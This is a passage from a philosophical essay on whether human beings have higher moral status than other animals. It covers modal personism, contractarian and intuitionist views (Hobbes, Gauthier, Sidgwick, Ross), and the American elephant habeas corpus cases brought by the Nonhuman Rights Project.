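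Liao's account gives Tom rights without relying on other people's abilities or on a nature that nobody can observe. But people value the genes for moral agency because they usually produce it, and in Tom they did not, so it is hard to say why they should still matter in his case.

The American philosopher Kagan (2016) suggests in *What's wrong with speciesism?* that what matters is what Tom could have been. Kagan long accepted Singer's charge of prejudice but came to doubt it. He thinks that most people are not speciesists but "modal personists" ("modal" refers to possibility), who hold that persons like Ruth count for more than animals, and that so does a being who could have been a person. Tom might be driving a bus too if his early development had gone differently, but nothing like this is true of the pig. Kagan is not confident that the view can be adequately defended.

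Kagan's definition covers those who could have been persons but no longer can, so it leaves out Ada, who may still become a person. McMahan points out that a baby born without most of its brain would then have a higher status than Ada, which he finds impossible to believe. Kagan could include beings who may still become persons, but then a late foetus might count for more than Tom, because it is closer to being a person, and a late abortion might be worse than killing him. Kagan would also have to include McMahan's dog once the treatment was possible.

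DeGrazia asks why a missed possibility should matter. When a football player misses an easy kick, the fans have more to regret than if the kick had been hopeless, but the team gets no points either way. Kagan suggested that it can be rational to regret a lost good more if it nearly happened. DeGrazia agrees, but thinks this justifies only regretting what happened to Tom, not giving him a higher status.

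DeGrazia also imagines two infants who will never be conscious. One could have developed normally, but the other has a genetic condition, and we are to assume that he could not have existed without the genes that cause it. Modal personism gives a higher status only to the first infant. Kagan accepts this, though he doubts that a small genetic change would have produced a different person. If he is wrong, doctors who found the cause of Tom's disability might also learn that Tom mattered less than they had thought. This seems the strongest objection to Kagan's view, because nobody would expect Tom's right to life to depend on a genetic test.

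McMahan's view of identity makes the problem worse. He thinks each of us is essentially a conscious mind, which does not exist until the brain can support consciousness. If Tom's brain was already impaired by then, there was never a time when *he* could have become a person, whatever caused the impairment. McMahan admits that this view is controversial.

### Tom as a brother and as one of us

Kittay rejects premise 1. She thinks philosophers are wrong to look for moral standing in a list of mental abilities. People also have standing through their relationships, and even someone who cannot talk is some mother's child. On this view, Tom matters partly as a son and a brother, and treating him like a pig would wrong his family too.

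If Tom's standing depended on Ruth's love, other people would only have to respect her attachment to him, and he would lose even that protection if his family died or abandoned him. Kittay's phrase avoids this difficulty, because Tom would still be some mother's child. But the pig has a mother too, so we still need a reason to count only human parents.

Scanlon suggests that being "of human born" gives other human beings a strong reason to grant Tom the same status as themselves. McMahan doubts that species membership gives them such a reason. People take pride in their nation and feel that it is part of who they are, but hardly anyone feels this way about being human rather than a rabbit. Defenders of Scanlon's suggestion can reply that the ways human beings move, touch and respond to each other create fellowship even with someone like Tom. However, this fellowship does more to explain why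 people care about him than to justify giving him a higher status, and it gives intelligent Martians no reason to respect him.

Another problem is that partiality has limits. A parent may spend her savings on her own child rather than a stranger's, but she may not take a kidney from the other child to give to her own, because both children matter equally. If favouring human beings is like favouring relatives, it would justify rescuing a person before a pig in a fire, but not killing the pig for dinner, unless the pig already mattered less.

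The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes, more practically, that we presume every human being has full moral status. It is hard to know what Tom understands, and mistakes could be terrible for him. Talking and gesturing to him as people would to anyone else may also help him develop abilities he would otherwise lack. These are good reasons to treat Tom as an equal whatever his test results. But the proposal seems to imply that he could lose this status if tests were perfectly reliable, and the entry concedes that it leaves out human beings who cannot respond to others at all.

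### Williams and Diamond against the demand for a reason

Bernard Williams rejected premise 5. In *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published after his death, he argues that "it's a human being" can be a reason in itself. If you hear that a human being is trapped in a burning building, you don't need to know that person's abilities before you try to help. Williams thinks that asking whether human beings *really* matter more than pigs is like asking how important they are to the universe, which has no point of view. He holds that we can judge only from a human point of view, and that even our admiration for reason and self-awareness is part of that view.

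Singer replies that racists could say the same about their own race. Williams answered that racists rarely offer "because he's white" as a complete reason, and usually claim that other races are stupid or dangerous, which critics can show to be false. By contrast, almost everyone understands "because he's human" without further explanation, and people use it to argue *against* racism. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against the charge that he underestimated the similarities between speciesism and racism.

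The difference is real, but it may exist because the victims of racism could argue back, so racists needed excuses, while animals cannot argue. A racist who had no false beliefs and kept other people as livestock simply because he put his own people first would be no better for being honest. So the analogy shows that "he's one of us" cannot justify treating outsiders however we like. It does not show that species is as irrelevant as race, because preferences of the same form can differ in how reasonable they are. For example, parents justify favouring their own children by saying that the children are theirs, and few people compare them to racists.

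Williams ends with a story about wise and benevolent aliens who decide that the world would be better without us. He thinks the right question for someone who agreed with them is "Which side are you on?" Most of us would probably fight the aliens. But people may defend themselves without believing that they matter more than their attackers, and a pig that understood the question would have as much reason to side with pigs.

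Kagan adds that Singer relies on intuition too. Singer counts the interests of beings that can feel and ignores those of plants, and Kagan doubts that anything except intuition supports drawing the line there. If Singer may rely on an intuition about sentience, a speciesist may rely on one about human beings. DeGrazia thinks Singer has more to say, since it may be that plants, like cars, can be damaged but not harmed. Hopster argues that Singer's principle fits with fairness and non-discrimination, which people already value, while giving extra weight to human pain looks like favouritism. This does give Singer an advantage, though people learned to value non-discrimination mainly among human beings, and whether it extends to pigs is what they disagree about. (Psychologists have also studied where speciesist intuitions come from, which may affect how far anyone should trust them.)

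The American philosopher Cora Diamond was a vegetarian, but she thought Singer had misunderstood why we do not eat people. In her 1978 essay "Eating Meat and Eating People", she points out that we do not eat our dead, even if they died in an accident and their flesh would be good to eat. A dead person can't suffer or reason, so neither ability explains this. Diamond thinks that in learning what a human being is, a child also learns that human beings have names and funerals and are not food. Ruth, Ada and Tom are all human beings in this sense, which is more than biological. We therefore don't first classify Tom as *Homo sapiens* and then need a bridging premise to tell us how to treat him.

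This seems a good description of how most people think about Tom. But people can learn to treat others badly through a concept, as they did through the concept of a slave. Diamond would reply that we can criticise our practices by comparing them with others of our own. Someone who gives one pig a name and eats another can be brought to feel that these practices conflict, and this is how she would argue against eating meat. This is a sensible way to argue with people who share most of our practices. However, people who share the concept of a human being still disagree about whether it includes embryos, and someone who has decided, like Singer, that the concept reflects a prejudice has no reason to start from it.

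### Whether the belief's popularity counts in its favour

Roger Wertheimer, another American philosopher, defends a weaker version of speciesism than the one Singer attacks. In *Slandering Speciesism*, he argues that people have always thought that being human is enough for our moral status but have never thought it necessary, as their stories about other intelligent beings show. On this view, Ruth, Ada and Tom have this status just because they are human. The view leaves open whether the pig has it too, and Wertheimer notes that many vegetarians are speciesists in this sense.

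Wertheimer thinks the popularity of the belief is evidence for it. He argues that if people are about equally competent to judge, a belief is more likely to be true the more of them hold it, so one that nearly everyone shares deserves a strong presumption in its favour, though further evidence could defeat it. He denies that speciesists have to prove their principle, because no moral principle this basic has an agreed justification, including Singer's utilitarianism. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas make a similar argument, modelled on G. E. Moore's reply to doubts that the external world exists. They say we are more certain that all human beings are morally equal, and superior to other animals, than that any argument against this is sound.

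If Kagan is right that most people are modal personists, Wertheimer loses his evidence. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, defends the usual view that speciesism is widespread. Jaquet opposes speciesism, but his conclusion gives Wertheimer some support. The support is limited because Jaquet counts people as speciesists if species membership causes them to favour human beings, whatever they think justifies doing so.

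Slavery was also once widely accepted. Wertheimer can reply that better arguments defeated the presumption in its favour, and that nobody has produced such arguments against speciesism. But agreement is weak evidence when everyone who agrees benefits from the belief. This applies to the belief that people may kill pigs for food, since pigs had no part in forming it. It applies much less to the belief that Tom's life matters as much as Ruth's, which requires other people to spend money and effort. The presumption is therefore strongest for the part of the common view that Wertheimer defends, and weakest for the claim that human beings have rights that no other animal has.

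Wertheimer answers the comparison with racism in a similar way. He says the racism that exactly matches his speciesism would be the belief that being white is enough for full moral status, which is harmless because it doesn't deny that status to anyone else. That is correct, but for the same reason his speciesism doesn't deny full moral status to the pig.

Wertheimer also tries to explain why species should matter. He argues that when we think about how we ought to treat others, we must think of them as members of some kind to which we also belong. He says this kind must be our species, because it explains more about our bodies, minds and social lives than any other category. But we also belong to the class of beings that can reason, which Kant considered morally important, and to the class that can suffer, which Singer does. Even if biologists learn most about us from our species, we would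 need another reason to use it in deciding whom we may kill. Wertheimer says his argument is not a deduction, and a doubter can accept everything he says about human biology without accepting his conclusion.

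## The elephant cases: courts asked why only humans have a right to liberty

Wertheimer thinks that being human is enough for full moral status but may not be necessary. American judges have had to decide a similar question about the legal right to liberty, because the Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, keeps asking them to free chimpanzees and elephants. The group relies on habeas corpus, a procedure that lets a prisoner, or someone acting for them, challenge an imprisonment in court. The judge orders the jailer to produce the prisoner and give a legal reason for holding them, and frees the prisoner if the reason is not good enough. The procedure can be used against private captors as well as governments.

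### Happy and the chimpanzees before her

Two of the group's early petitions in New York were for chimpanzees named Tommy and Kiko. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026), the retired judge recounts that Tommy lived in a small cage on a used-trailer lot and Kiko in a cage in a cement storefront. The group argued that confining them at all was unlawful because chimpanzees are autonomous, meaning that they direct their own behaviour. It did not allege cruelty. The courts rejected the petitions, holding that a chimpanzee is not a "person".

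In 2018 the group petitioned to have Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for over forty years, moved to a sanctuary. Happy lived next to the zoo's only other elephant, but the zoo kept them apart because they did not get on. The group accepted that the zoo was obeying every law on elephant care. It submitted statements from scientists that elephants remember, plan, communicate and respond to death. Happy had apparently recognised her reflection in a mirror experiment published in 2006. The zoo's chief veterinarian thought the move would endanger her health. The trial judge found Happy to be an intelligent, autonomous being who might be entitled to liberty, but dismissed the petition because the chimpanzee rulings were binding. By the time the case reached the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, Korsgaard and Singer had submitted briefs.

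### Why the majority refused

The court ruled against Happy in June 2022 by 5 votes to 2. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore, in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, accepted that elephants are intelligent but thought this irrelevant. She wrote that habeas corpus protects people's freedom "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". No American court had applied it to an animal. She also pointed out that the group wanted Happy moved to a different enclosure, not set free. New York courts generally grant the writ only to someone entitled to immediate release.

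DiFiore then connected rights with duties, arguing that legal persons can often have both, while animals can take on duties "neither individually nor collectively". Corporations are also legal persons, but they have duties and can't be physically confined.

She also feared that a ruling for Happy would threaten farming, medical research and even pet ownership. She asked about dolphins, dogs, cows, pigs and chickens, some of which live in far more restrictive conditions than Happy. Judges could not sort them by intelligence, because nobody would accept such a test for human beings. She concluded that any change should come from the legislature, which had already passed many laws against cruelty.

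The two dissenting judges, Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera, thought these fears exaggerated. Wilson argued that habeas corpus decides one case at a time, so freeing Happy would not free any other elephant. Rivera added that for thousands of years people have bred dogs, horses and chickens, but not elephants, to live alongside them. DiFiore seems right to find this distinction weak. Domesticated pigs are still uncomfortable in crates, and if autonomy gives Happy a claim to liberty, many pigs probably have some claim too. But that implication counts against the dissenters only if we already know that pigs have no such claim. A conclusion can be true even if acting on it would be very disruptive, although judges have good reason to leave disruptive changes to elected legislators.

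### Slaves, wives and the charge of circularity

Wilson drew his main argument from history. In 1772 Lord Mansfield used habeas corpus to free James Somerset, an enslaved man whose owner had put him on a ship bound for Jamaica. In 1860 the New York Court of Appeals itself upheld the release of eight people whom Juliet Lemmon had brought into the state as her slaves. Judges also used the writ to release wives whose husbands had locked them up, at a time when a married woman had almost no legal existence of her own. Sometimes they moved a person from one custodian to another. In 1724 they sent a ten-year-old girl to live with her uncle, although she was very unwilling to go. So a petition had never failed just because the law regarded the prisoner as property, or because the prisoner could not simply walk free.

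DiFiore called this "an odious comparison". Wilson was aware of the comparison's danger. He had opened his dissent with the story of Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the same zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. He wrote that people had long justified slavery by likening Africans to animals, and that some animal rights campaigns had repeated the insult. His own comparison concerned what the writ can do, not how much elephants resemble slaves.

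The history does show that a prisoner needs no recognised legal right to liberty before a court can grant the writ. It does not show that the prisoner can be an elephant, because Somerset, the Lemmon slaves and the imprisoned wives were all human. DiFiore could say that the judges freed them because they were human beings whom the law had failed to treat as such. Wilson could say that the judges freed them because their confinement was unjust. Both explanations fit every case he cites, so we would need some other reason to choose between them. (The Lemmon case is also a less daring precedent than it looks, since a New York statute already freed slaves whose owners brought them into the state.)

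Rivera accused the majority of reasoning in a circle. She read it as holding that animals cannot use habeas corpus because they are not human, and that humans can because they are not animals. "But, of course, humans are animals," she added. If DiFiore meant to explain why only humans should have the right, the charge is fair. If she was only reporting what New York law has recognised so far, her sentence is not circular, but it doesn't answer Rivera, who was asking what the law ought to recognise.

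Rivera argued that the right to be free comes from the "sanctity of the body and the life of autonomous beings" and needs no legislation. This explains why Happy might have the right, but not why a newborn does, since a newborn does not yet direct her life in the way Rivera describes. Rivera clearly thought that infants have legal protection, but that protection would need another basis.

### The meaning of "person" in Colorado

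The Colorado Supreme Court considered a petition on behalf of five elderly African elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. At the hearing, according to ABC News' *Can an elephant sue to leave a zoo?*, Justice Melissa Hart wondered about people's pets and asked, "How do I know when it stops?" In January 2025 the court ruled 6-0 against the elephants, with one justice not taking part.

The Colorado court's main ground was narrower than New York's. Justice Berkenkotter (2025), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society*, wrote that habeas corpus in Colorado depends on a statute, which offers it to "any person". The state's general definition of "person" lists individuals, corporations and other legal entities, and dictionaries define a person as a human being. She also thought that legislators would have said so if they had wanted to let elephants sue. Because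 an elephant is not a person under the statute, the elephants had no standing, the right to bring a case. She added that the court would have reached the same result without the statute, and she quoted DiFiore's sentence about humans with approval, but neither was necessary to the decision.

This is a reasonable way to read a statute. The definition includes corporations, so "person" cannot mean only "human being" throughout Colorado law, but it's very unlikely that the legislators had elephants in mind. However, this reading doesn't explain why only humans have a right to liberty. The legislature could add "or elephant" to the definition next year, and the elephants would gain a legal right although nothing about them had changed.

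A court only has to justify its reading of the law, so it may properly stop at a statute or a precedent without showing that the legislature or the earlier judges were right. A philosopher who stops there has not answered the question, because a doubter can still ask why the law should be that way. DiFiore's position was harder than Berkenkotter's, because she accepted that in New York the courts, not the legislature, ultimately define the scope of the writ. She could still leave the moral debate to others, as she did, and defer to the assumptions about animals in New York's statutes. But legislators who took up the question would need their own reasons.

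### Later petitions

No American court has granted one of the group's petitions, although in 2016 a court in Argentina ordered a zoo chimpanzee named Cecilia moved to a sanctuary. In October 2025, the Michigan Court of Appeals also held that chimpanzees are not "persons" for habeas corpus (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2025).

In the same month the group petitioned for five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo. In *Judge Issues Pennsylvania's First Habeas Corpus Order for Nonhuman Animals*, Holt (2026) celebrated an order that would have required the zoo to justify the elephants' confinement, but only if it failed to get the case dismissed. The zoo argued that animals are property and that only humans have a right to bodily liberty, as Species Unite's *Pittsburgh Zoo elephant case will head to Pennsylvania Superior Court* reports. On 12 February 2026 the Allegheny County Court of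 Common Pleas dismissed the petition and a related one from another county (*Order of Court*, 2026). The judge gave no reasons in the order. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2026) said the same day that it would appeal.

The most important open case concerns Mari and Vaigai, two Asian elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. In January, Hiraoka ruled against them for Hawaiʻi's appeals court (*Summary Disposition Order*, 2026). Aloha State Daily's *Are elephants people?* (2026) reports Hiraoka's reasoning that "person" and "animal" are separate categories throughout the common law, for example in the rules on theft. The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court agreed in June to hear the case (*Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). Civil Beat's *Should animals have human rights* (2026) suggests that a ruling would probably bind only the parties, though lawyers elsewhere would certainly cite a victory.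 The judges heard arguments in November (Ladao, *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*, 2026) and had apparently not ruled by early December.

### Must someone with rights have duties?

DiFiore's argument about duties goes back to Tommy's case, in which a New York appeals court held in 2014 that it would be inappropriate to give chimpanzees legal rights because they cannot bear legal duties or answer for what they do. Fahey rejected this in a 2018 opinion, and he repeated in his brief for Mari and Vaigai that a right to liberty need not depend on the ability to bear duties. Infants and comatose adults cannot bear them either, but nobody would object to a habeas petition on behalf of a child.

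Wilson thought the argument confuses those who can confer rights with those who can hold them. He borrowed an analysis from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. If you have a right that I stay off your land, I have a duty to you to stay off it. Every right comes with a duty, but someone else has the duty. Wilson concluded that animals already have many rights, since the law forbids people to torture dogs or shoot bald eagles. This doesn't follow, because the law also forbids people to knock down historic buildings, and we don't infer that the buildings have rights. A duty may protect something without being owed to it, which is how Kant saw the duty to be kind to animals. But Wilson needs only the weaker claim that a being can hold rights without having duties, as infants seem to.

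DiFiore's word "collectively" suggests the reply that infants belong to a species whose members can normally bear duties. This is Cohen's appeal to kinds, and it leaves the same question of why other people's abilities should determine what a particular child is owed.

Wilson's own explanation was that we give rights to children and profoundly disabled adults "simply because we, as a society, want to". He thought it doesn't matter whether our motive is sympathy, God's command or fear of eugenics. This is a plausible account of legal rights, but it helps Happy less than Wilson hoped, because DiFiore can answer that New Yorkers, through their legislature, have not yet wanted to give elephants a right to liberty. It is also hard to reconcile with the Lemmon case, in which the first judge to free the slaves held that nobody can own a slave "by the law of nature". Presumably that judge thought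 slaves had a claim to freedom even in states where society did not want them to have it.

### Morality as a bargain

The idea that rights go with duties makes more sense if morality is a kind of agreement. Berkenkotter cites a 2019 Connecticut ruling that elephants could not seek habeas corpus because they cannot bear the duties required by the "social compact" behind the state's constitution. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of the agreement view in *Leviathan* (1651), and the Canadian-born philosopher David Gauthier defended a modern one in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Both try to show that people who want to do well for themselves have reason to accept limits on what they do.

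Suppose two farmers, Mara and Owen, live side by side with no police. Each can steal the other's grain or leave it alone. The table shows how many tonnes each ends up with.

| | Owen leaves her grain alone | Owen steals |
|---|---|---|
| Mara leaves his grain alone | Mara 3, Owen 3 | Mara 0, Owen 4 |
| Mara steals | Mara 4, Owen 0 | Mara 1, Owen 1 |

If Owen doesn't steal, Mara gets 4 by stealing and 3 by not stealing. If Owen steals, she gets 1 by stealing and 0 by not stealing. So whatever Owen does, Mara does better by stealing, and the same is true for him. But if both steal, they get 1 each, partly because they spend their nights raiding and standing guard. If neither steals, they get 3 each. Both therefore gain from an agreement not to steal, provided each can rely on the other to keep it.

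Hobbes's solution was a ruler strong enough to punish people who break agreements. If the ruler fines thieves 2 tonnes, Mara gets only 2 by robbing an honest neighbour, less than the 3 she would get by leaving his grain alone. Gauthier thought people could manage largely without the ruler if they became disposed to keep agreements with others who had the same disposition. Suppose Owen has this disposition and can recognise an honest neighbour. If Mara means to cheat, she gets 1 if he notices, because both then steal, and 4 if he does not. If the chance that he notices is *p*, she can expect 4 − 3*p* from cheating. When *p* is above one third, this is less than the 3 she would get by being honest.

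This is a serious attempt to justify morality by reason alone, and in one way it does better than Gewirth's. A burglar can hardly deny that he wants to be better off, though he can deny that his needs give him rights. The argument gives him a reason to support rules against theft and usually to keep them, although he may still steal when he is sure nobody will find out.

Now suppose that Mara's neighbour is a being that cannot steal, help her or understand an agreement. She gets 4 tonnes if she takes what it needs and 3 if she does not. She also gave up a tonne by leaving Owen's grain alone, but their agreement stopped him from stealing too, so she ended up with 3 tonnes instead of 1. This neighbour can't steal, so she would get nothing in return for giving up a tonne. Happy is slightly different because, as Wilson pointed out, she could trample her keepers. But she can't promise not to trample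 them in return for better treatment, and the zoo can protect them with a fence.

A newborn is in the same position. Hobbes wrote that people cannot make covenants with animals, because animals do not understand our speech. He also wrote that there is no law over children and the mad, just as there is none over animals, because they never had the power to make a covenant. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Most babies will grow up and have something to offer, which gives a community a reason to raise enough of them, but not a reason to spare any particular one, and a baby who is killed can never retaliate. Future contributions also give no reason to protect a child who will always depend on others.

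Even competent adults may be left out if they are weak enough. Slaves could keep agreements as well as their owners, but an owner with enough guns may gain more from slavery than from dealing fairly. Gauthier tried to exclude such cases by requiring that no one bargain from a position gained by making the others worse off. The requirement is fair, but an owner who cares only about his own advantage has no obvious reason to accept it.

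### Trustees for those who cannot bargain

Defenders of the contract tradition can reply that others can bargain on behalf of infants. If Mara has a baby she loves, she will refuse any agreement that allows Owen to harm the child, and Owen will accept this if he gains enough from the rest of the agreement. She acts as the baby's trustee, much as a legal guardian looks after a child's property.

This protects the baby only as long as somebody with bargaining power cares about her. It gives a much-loved dog more protection than an orphan nobody loves, who gets none. It could also protect elephants, since some people care enough about them to have spent years in court on their behalf.

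A more generous version gives every helpless being a trustee, whether or not anybody loves it. Scanlon, who thinks we should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject, considers asking what a trustee for a being that cannot speak for itself could reasonably reject. This suits his theory because the people in it already want to justify their conduct to others. Hobbes's and Gauthier's bargainers only want to do well for themselves, and appointing trustees for orphans would burden them without any benefit. Anyone who insists on appointing such trustees already believes that orphans matter for their own sake, which the agreement was supposed to explain.

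Courts can appoint guardians without settling this, because children already count under the law. It is harder for a court to decide who should speak for an elephant. In Colorado, the trial judge ruled that the Nonhuman Rights Project could not act for the five elephants because it had not shown that it was better placed than the zoo to speak for them.

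## Sidgwick, Ross and the claim that basic moral truths are self-evident

Intuitionists think a person can be justified in believing without an argument that, for example, orphans matter for their own sake, because some moral truths are self-evident. They disagree about which truths these are. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), thought a few very abstract principles were self-evident, and these led him to utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness as we can. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), thought several duties, more specific than Sidgwick's principles, were self-evident, and he used them to argue against utilitarianism.

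### Sidgwick's axioms

Sidgwick wanted principles that were both certain and informative. He warned against "sham-axioms", which seem certain only because they are more or less tautologies. "We should give every human being the respect that human beings deserve" would be an example. Nobody could deny it, but it would still be true if human beings deserved no more respect than pigs.

Three principles seemed self-evident to him:

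- *Justice.* If it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it cannot be right for A to treat B in that way merely because they are two different individuals. There must be a difference in their natures or circumstances that gives a reasonable ground for treating them differently.
- *Prudence.* We should care equally about every part of our lives. The mere fact that a pleasure will come later is no reason to care about it less.
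- *Benevolence.* The good of one individual matters no more than the good of any other, from what Sidgwick calls the point of view "of the Universe", unless we have reason to expect more good in one case. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, and not just at part of it.

Sidgwick compared the principles of prudence and benevolence to the mathematical axiom that if you add equals to equals, the totals are equal. He thought "I ought to keep my promises" might be true but, unlike those principles, needed a justification.

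A newborn and a pig differ in nature, but the principle of justice does not settle whether this difference is a reasonable ground for killing one and not the other. Sidgwick says the principle's main effect is to put the burden of proof on someone who treats another in a way he would complain about if it were done to him.

The principle of benevolence is more definite, because Sidgwick's "individuals" include all beings that can feel. In a later chapter, he calls it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave any sentient being's pleasure out of the happiness we should aim at. He admits that comparing our pleasures with those of animals is even harder than comparing them with other people's, but points out that everyone who thinks animals' feelings count has this problem. He also thinks common sense supports him, because he believes most of us find Kant's kind of view, on which our duties concerning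 animals are only indirect, a "hard-hearted paradox".

So a pig's pain matters as much as an equal pain in a newborn. Killing the newborn would still usually be worse, because she can probably expect decades of happiness and her parents would grieve for her. Most people would agree, but under this principle the reason is the greater loss of good, not that the newborn is human. If she had an incurable illness and no family, and the pig had years of contented life ahead, the principle could favour the pig.

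Bernard Williams objected that the universe has no point of view. But Sidgwick half apologises for the phrase "the point of view of the universe", and he needs only the claim that people can compare two goods without favouring either. Williams might answer that people would still be using human standards. That is true, but someone can judge by human standards that a pig's pain is as bad as a baby's.

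Sidgwick's axioms do not specify what is good, so he argues separately that happiness is the only ultimate good. He asks his readers to consult their own intuition, and then appeals to common sense, because he thinks people commonly value knowledge, beauty and freedom roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. He concedes that this second argument is not conclusive, because some cultivated people value such things for their own sake. Someone could therefore accept all his axioms and still think that human lives usually contain goods, such as knowledge, that a pig's life lacks.

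### Does "humans matter more" pass his tests?

Sidgwick knew that people often mistake other things for insight, and he gave four conditions that a proposition must meet to have the highest certainty available:

1. Its terms must be clear and precise.
2. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection. A strong feeling can pass for an intuition, and so can an opinion we have heard many times. Well-brought-up people see at a glance what is polite, as clearly as they see what is right, although only custom makes it polite.
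3. It must be consistent with the other propositions we accept as self-evident.
4. Other people must not deny it, unless we have more reason to suspect a mistake in their minds than in our own.

Sidgwick thought that the rules of ordinary morality fail as self-evident truths. *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions* explains that he found them unclear or, where they were clear, disputed or in conflict with one another. For example, nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but they disagree about promises made to a liar or to a person who has since died.

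"Humans matter more" fails the first test as it stands, because it could mean several things. It might mean that pain is worse when a human being feels it than when another animal feels equal pain, or that killing a human being is worse than killing another animal, however much good each would have had in its life. Both versions are reasonably precise, though they leave open whether "human being" includes embryos.

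The result of the second test depends on who is reflecting. Consider Tom, the man with a profound cognitive disability, and the pig that reasons about as well as he does. Many people who think hard about the two are still sure that killing Tom would be worse. Others find that their confidence weakens when they imagine intelligent Martians, since they would not want to rank a Martian philosopher below Tom, and they begin to doubt that species was what they cared about. Fellow feeling for our own species and a lifetime of eating pork are also just the kinds of influence Sidgwick warned about. (Psychologists have tried to measure such influences.)

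The claim about pain contradicts Sidgwick's principle of benevolence, so they cannot both be self-evident. According to Sidgwick, such a conflict proves that at least one of the two is mistaken, but not which. A defender of human priority could make them consistent by restricting the principle of benevolence to human beings. But she would have to find the restricted principle self-evident too, rather than adopt it only to save her view.

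Both versions fail the fourth test. Singer and Korsgaard deny that species matters in this way, and nobody has shown that they are worse at moral reflection than their opponents. Sidgwick's principle of benevolence also has trouble with this test. Williams rejected the impartial standpoint the principle relies on, and Ross denied that we should always do whatever produces the most good. Sidgwick says that disagreement with an equal should leave us neutral, at least for a time, and that we will then alternate between neutrality and belief. If we apply his test strictly, we can be certain neither that human beings matter more nor that equal goods matter equally.

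### Ross's seven duties

Ross thought that utilitarians had made morality too simple. When an ordinary person keeps a promise, he is usually thinking about having made it, not about the total good that will result. Ross therefore suggested seven kinds of duty, without claiming that the list was complete.

| Duty | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise I have made, including the implicit promise not to lie |
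| Reparation | A wrong I have done |
| Gratitude | Something others have done for me |
| Justice | A mismatch between people's happiness and what they deserve |
| Beneficence | The fact that I can improve the condition of other beings |
| Self-improvement | The fact that I can become more virtuous or intelligent |
| Non-maleficence | The fact that I could injure others |

Ross calls these prima facie duties. Each is a consideration that would settle what we ought to do if nothing counted against it. If you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could help at a serious accident on the way, you should help. The promise still counts, and you should make it up to your friend later. Ross thinks we can be certain of the general duties but never of what to do when they conflict. He compares judging an act with judging a poem, where we have no rule for working out its overall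 merit from its particular beauties and faults.

To show that promises matter in themselves, Ross supposes that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else, with everything else equal. A utilitarian has to say that we should break the promise, but Ross thinks hardly anyone would believe this on reflection. Utilitarians may answer that breaking promises damages trust. Ross replies that we can include this damage in the totals and still suppose that breaking the promise produces slightly more good. He also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. He thinks the promise would still bind, even though nobody else will ever know whether it was kept.

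Sidgwick and Ross are closer than their conclusions suggest, since Ross also finds it self-evident that we have a prima facie duty to produce as much good as we can. They disagree about whether anything else counts in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) says that nobody before Ross, including Sidgwick, had fully worked out the idea of a prima facie duty. The idea matters for Sidgwick's third test because "always keep your promises" and "always relieve distress" contradict each other when we cannot do both, but two prima facie duties can conflict without either being false, just as two forces can pull a body in different directions.

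### Species in Ross's list

None of the seven duties mentions species. Beneficence rests on the existence of "other beings" whose virtue, intelligence or pleasure we can increase, and pigs can certainly feel pleasure. The duties apply to the newborn and the pig in much the same way. Nobody can make a promise to either, and neither has earned a reward. We can injure or benefit both, and perhaps owe reparation to both if we have injured them. The main difference is that we can help the newborn become wise and good. That gives her a larger claim on our beneficence than the pig has, but it strengthens Tom's claim much less.

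A defender of human priority might propose an eighth duty. Ross says special duties arise from relationships such as parent and child, friend and friend, or "fellow countryman to fellow countryman", and perhaps being fellow human beings is another. In one passage he says that a benefactor has a claim on us as "a man", in addition to his claim as our benefactor. But that remark only makes being human enough for a claim, as Wertheimer thought, and doesn't show that pigs have a weaker one.

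Ross's method supports human priority more than his list does. He held that the convictions of thoughtful, educated people are "the data of ethics", as observations are the data of science, and that we should reject one only if it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. Most thoughtful people believe that killing a newborn is worse than killing a pig, so on this method the belief starts with a presumption in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Ross appeals sometimes to the educated and sometimes to the "plain man", and that he would weaken his case against utilitarians if he were willing to revise the plain man's views very much. But he allowed that research into the origins of our strongest moral repulsions might show that some are relics of old taboos.

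In a passage that appears in *W. D. Ross (1877-1971) on Animal Rights* (2007), Ross rejects the view that our duty to an animal, like an owner's duty to a historic house, is really a duty to other people. He argues that we avoid hurting animals out of concern for what they feel, not to use them as a "practising-ground for virtue". But he finds it "not at all clear" whether animals have rights. He tentatively says that they do not, because a right is something its holder can justly claim and animals cannot make claims. Newborns cannot make claims either, but Ross sets infants aside as a more complicated case because they will probably become moral agents. He never explains why becoming moral agents later should give them a right now.

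### What "self-evident" means

The American philosopher Robert Audi defines a self-evident proposition as a truth that you are justified in believing if you understand it adequately, and that you know if you believe it because of that understanding. Russ Shafer-Landau's definition requires you to consider the proposition attentively as well as understand it.

Being self-evident is different from being obvious. As Bedke explains, a proposition can be obvious to one person and not to another, but it is either self-evident or not. It is obvious that the world is bigger than a football, but people know this from experience and not just from understanding the words. It is self-evident but not immediately obvious that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, because most people have to think for a moment to see that she could carry her daughter's embryo. In Sarah McGrath's example, it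 is obvious to most adults now that encouraging children to smoke is wrong, but someone who has never heard that smoking is harmful could understand the claim perfectly and have no reason to believe it.

A self-evident truth needs no proof, but it may still have one. Price thought such truths could not be proved, and Ross once wrote as if he agreed. People can also know a self-evident truth without knowing that it is self-evident, so MacIntyre could have known some even though he thought there were none.

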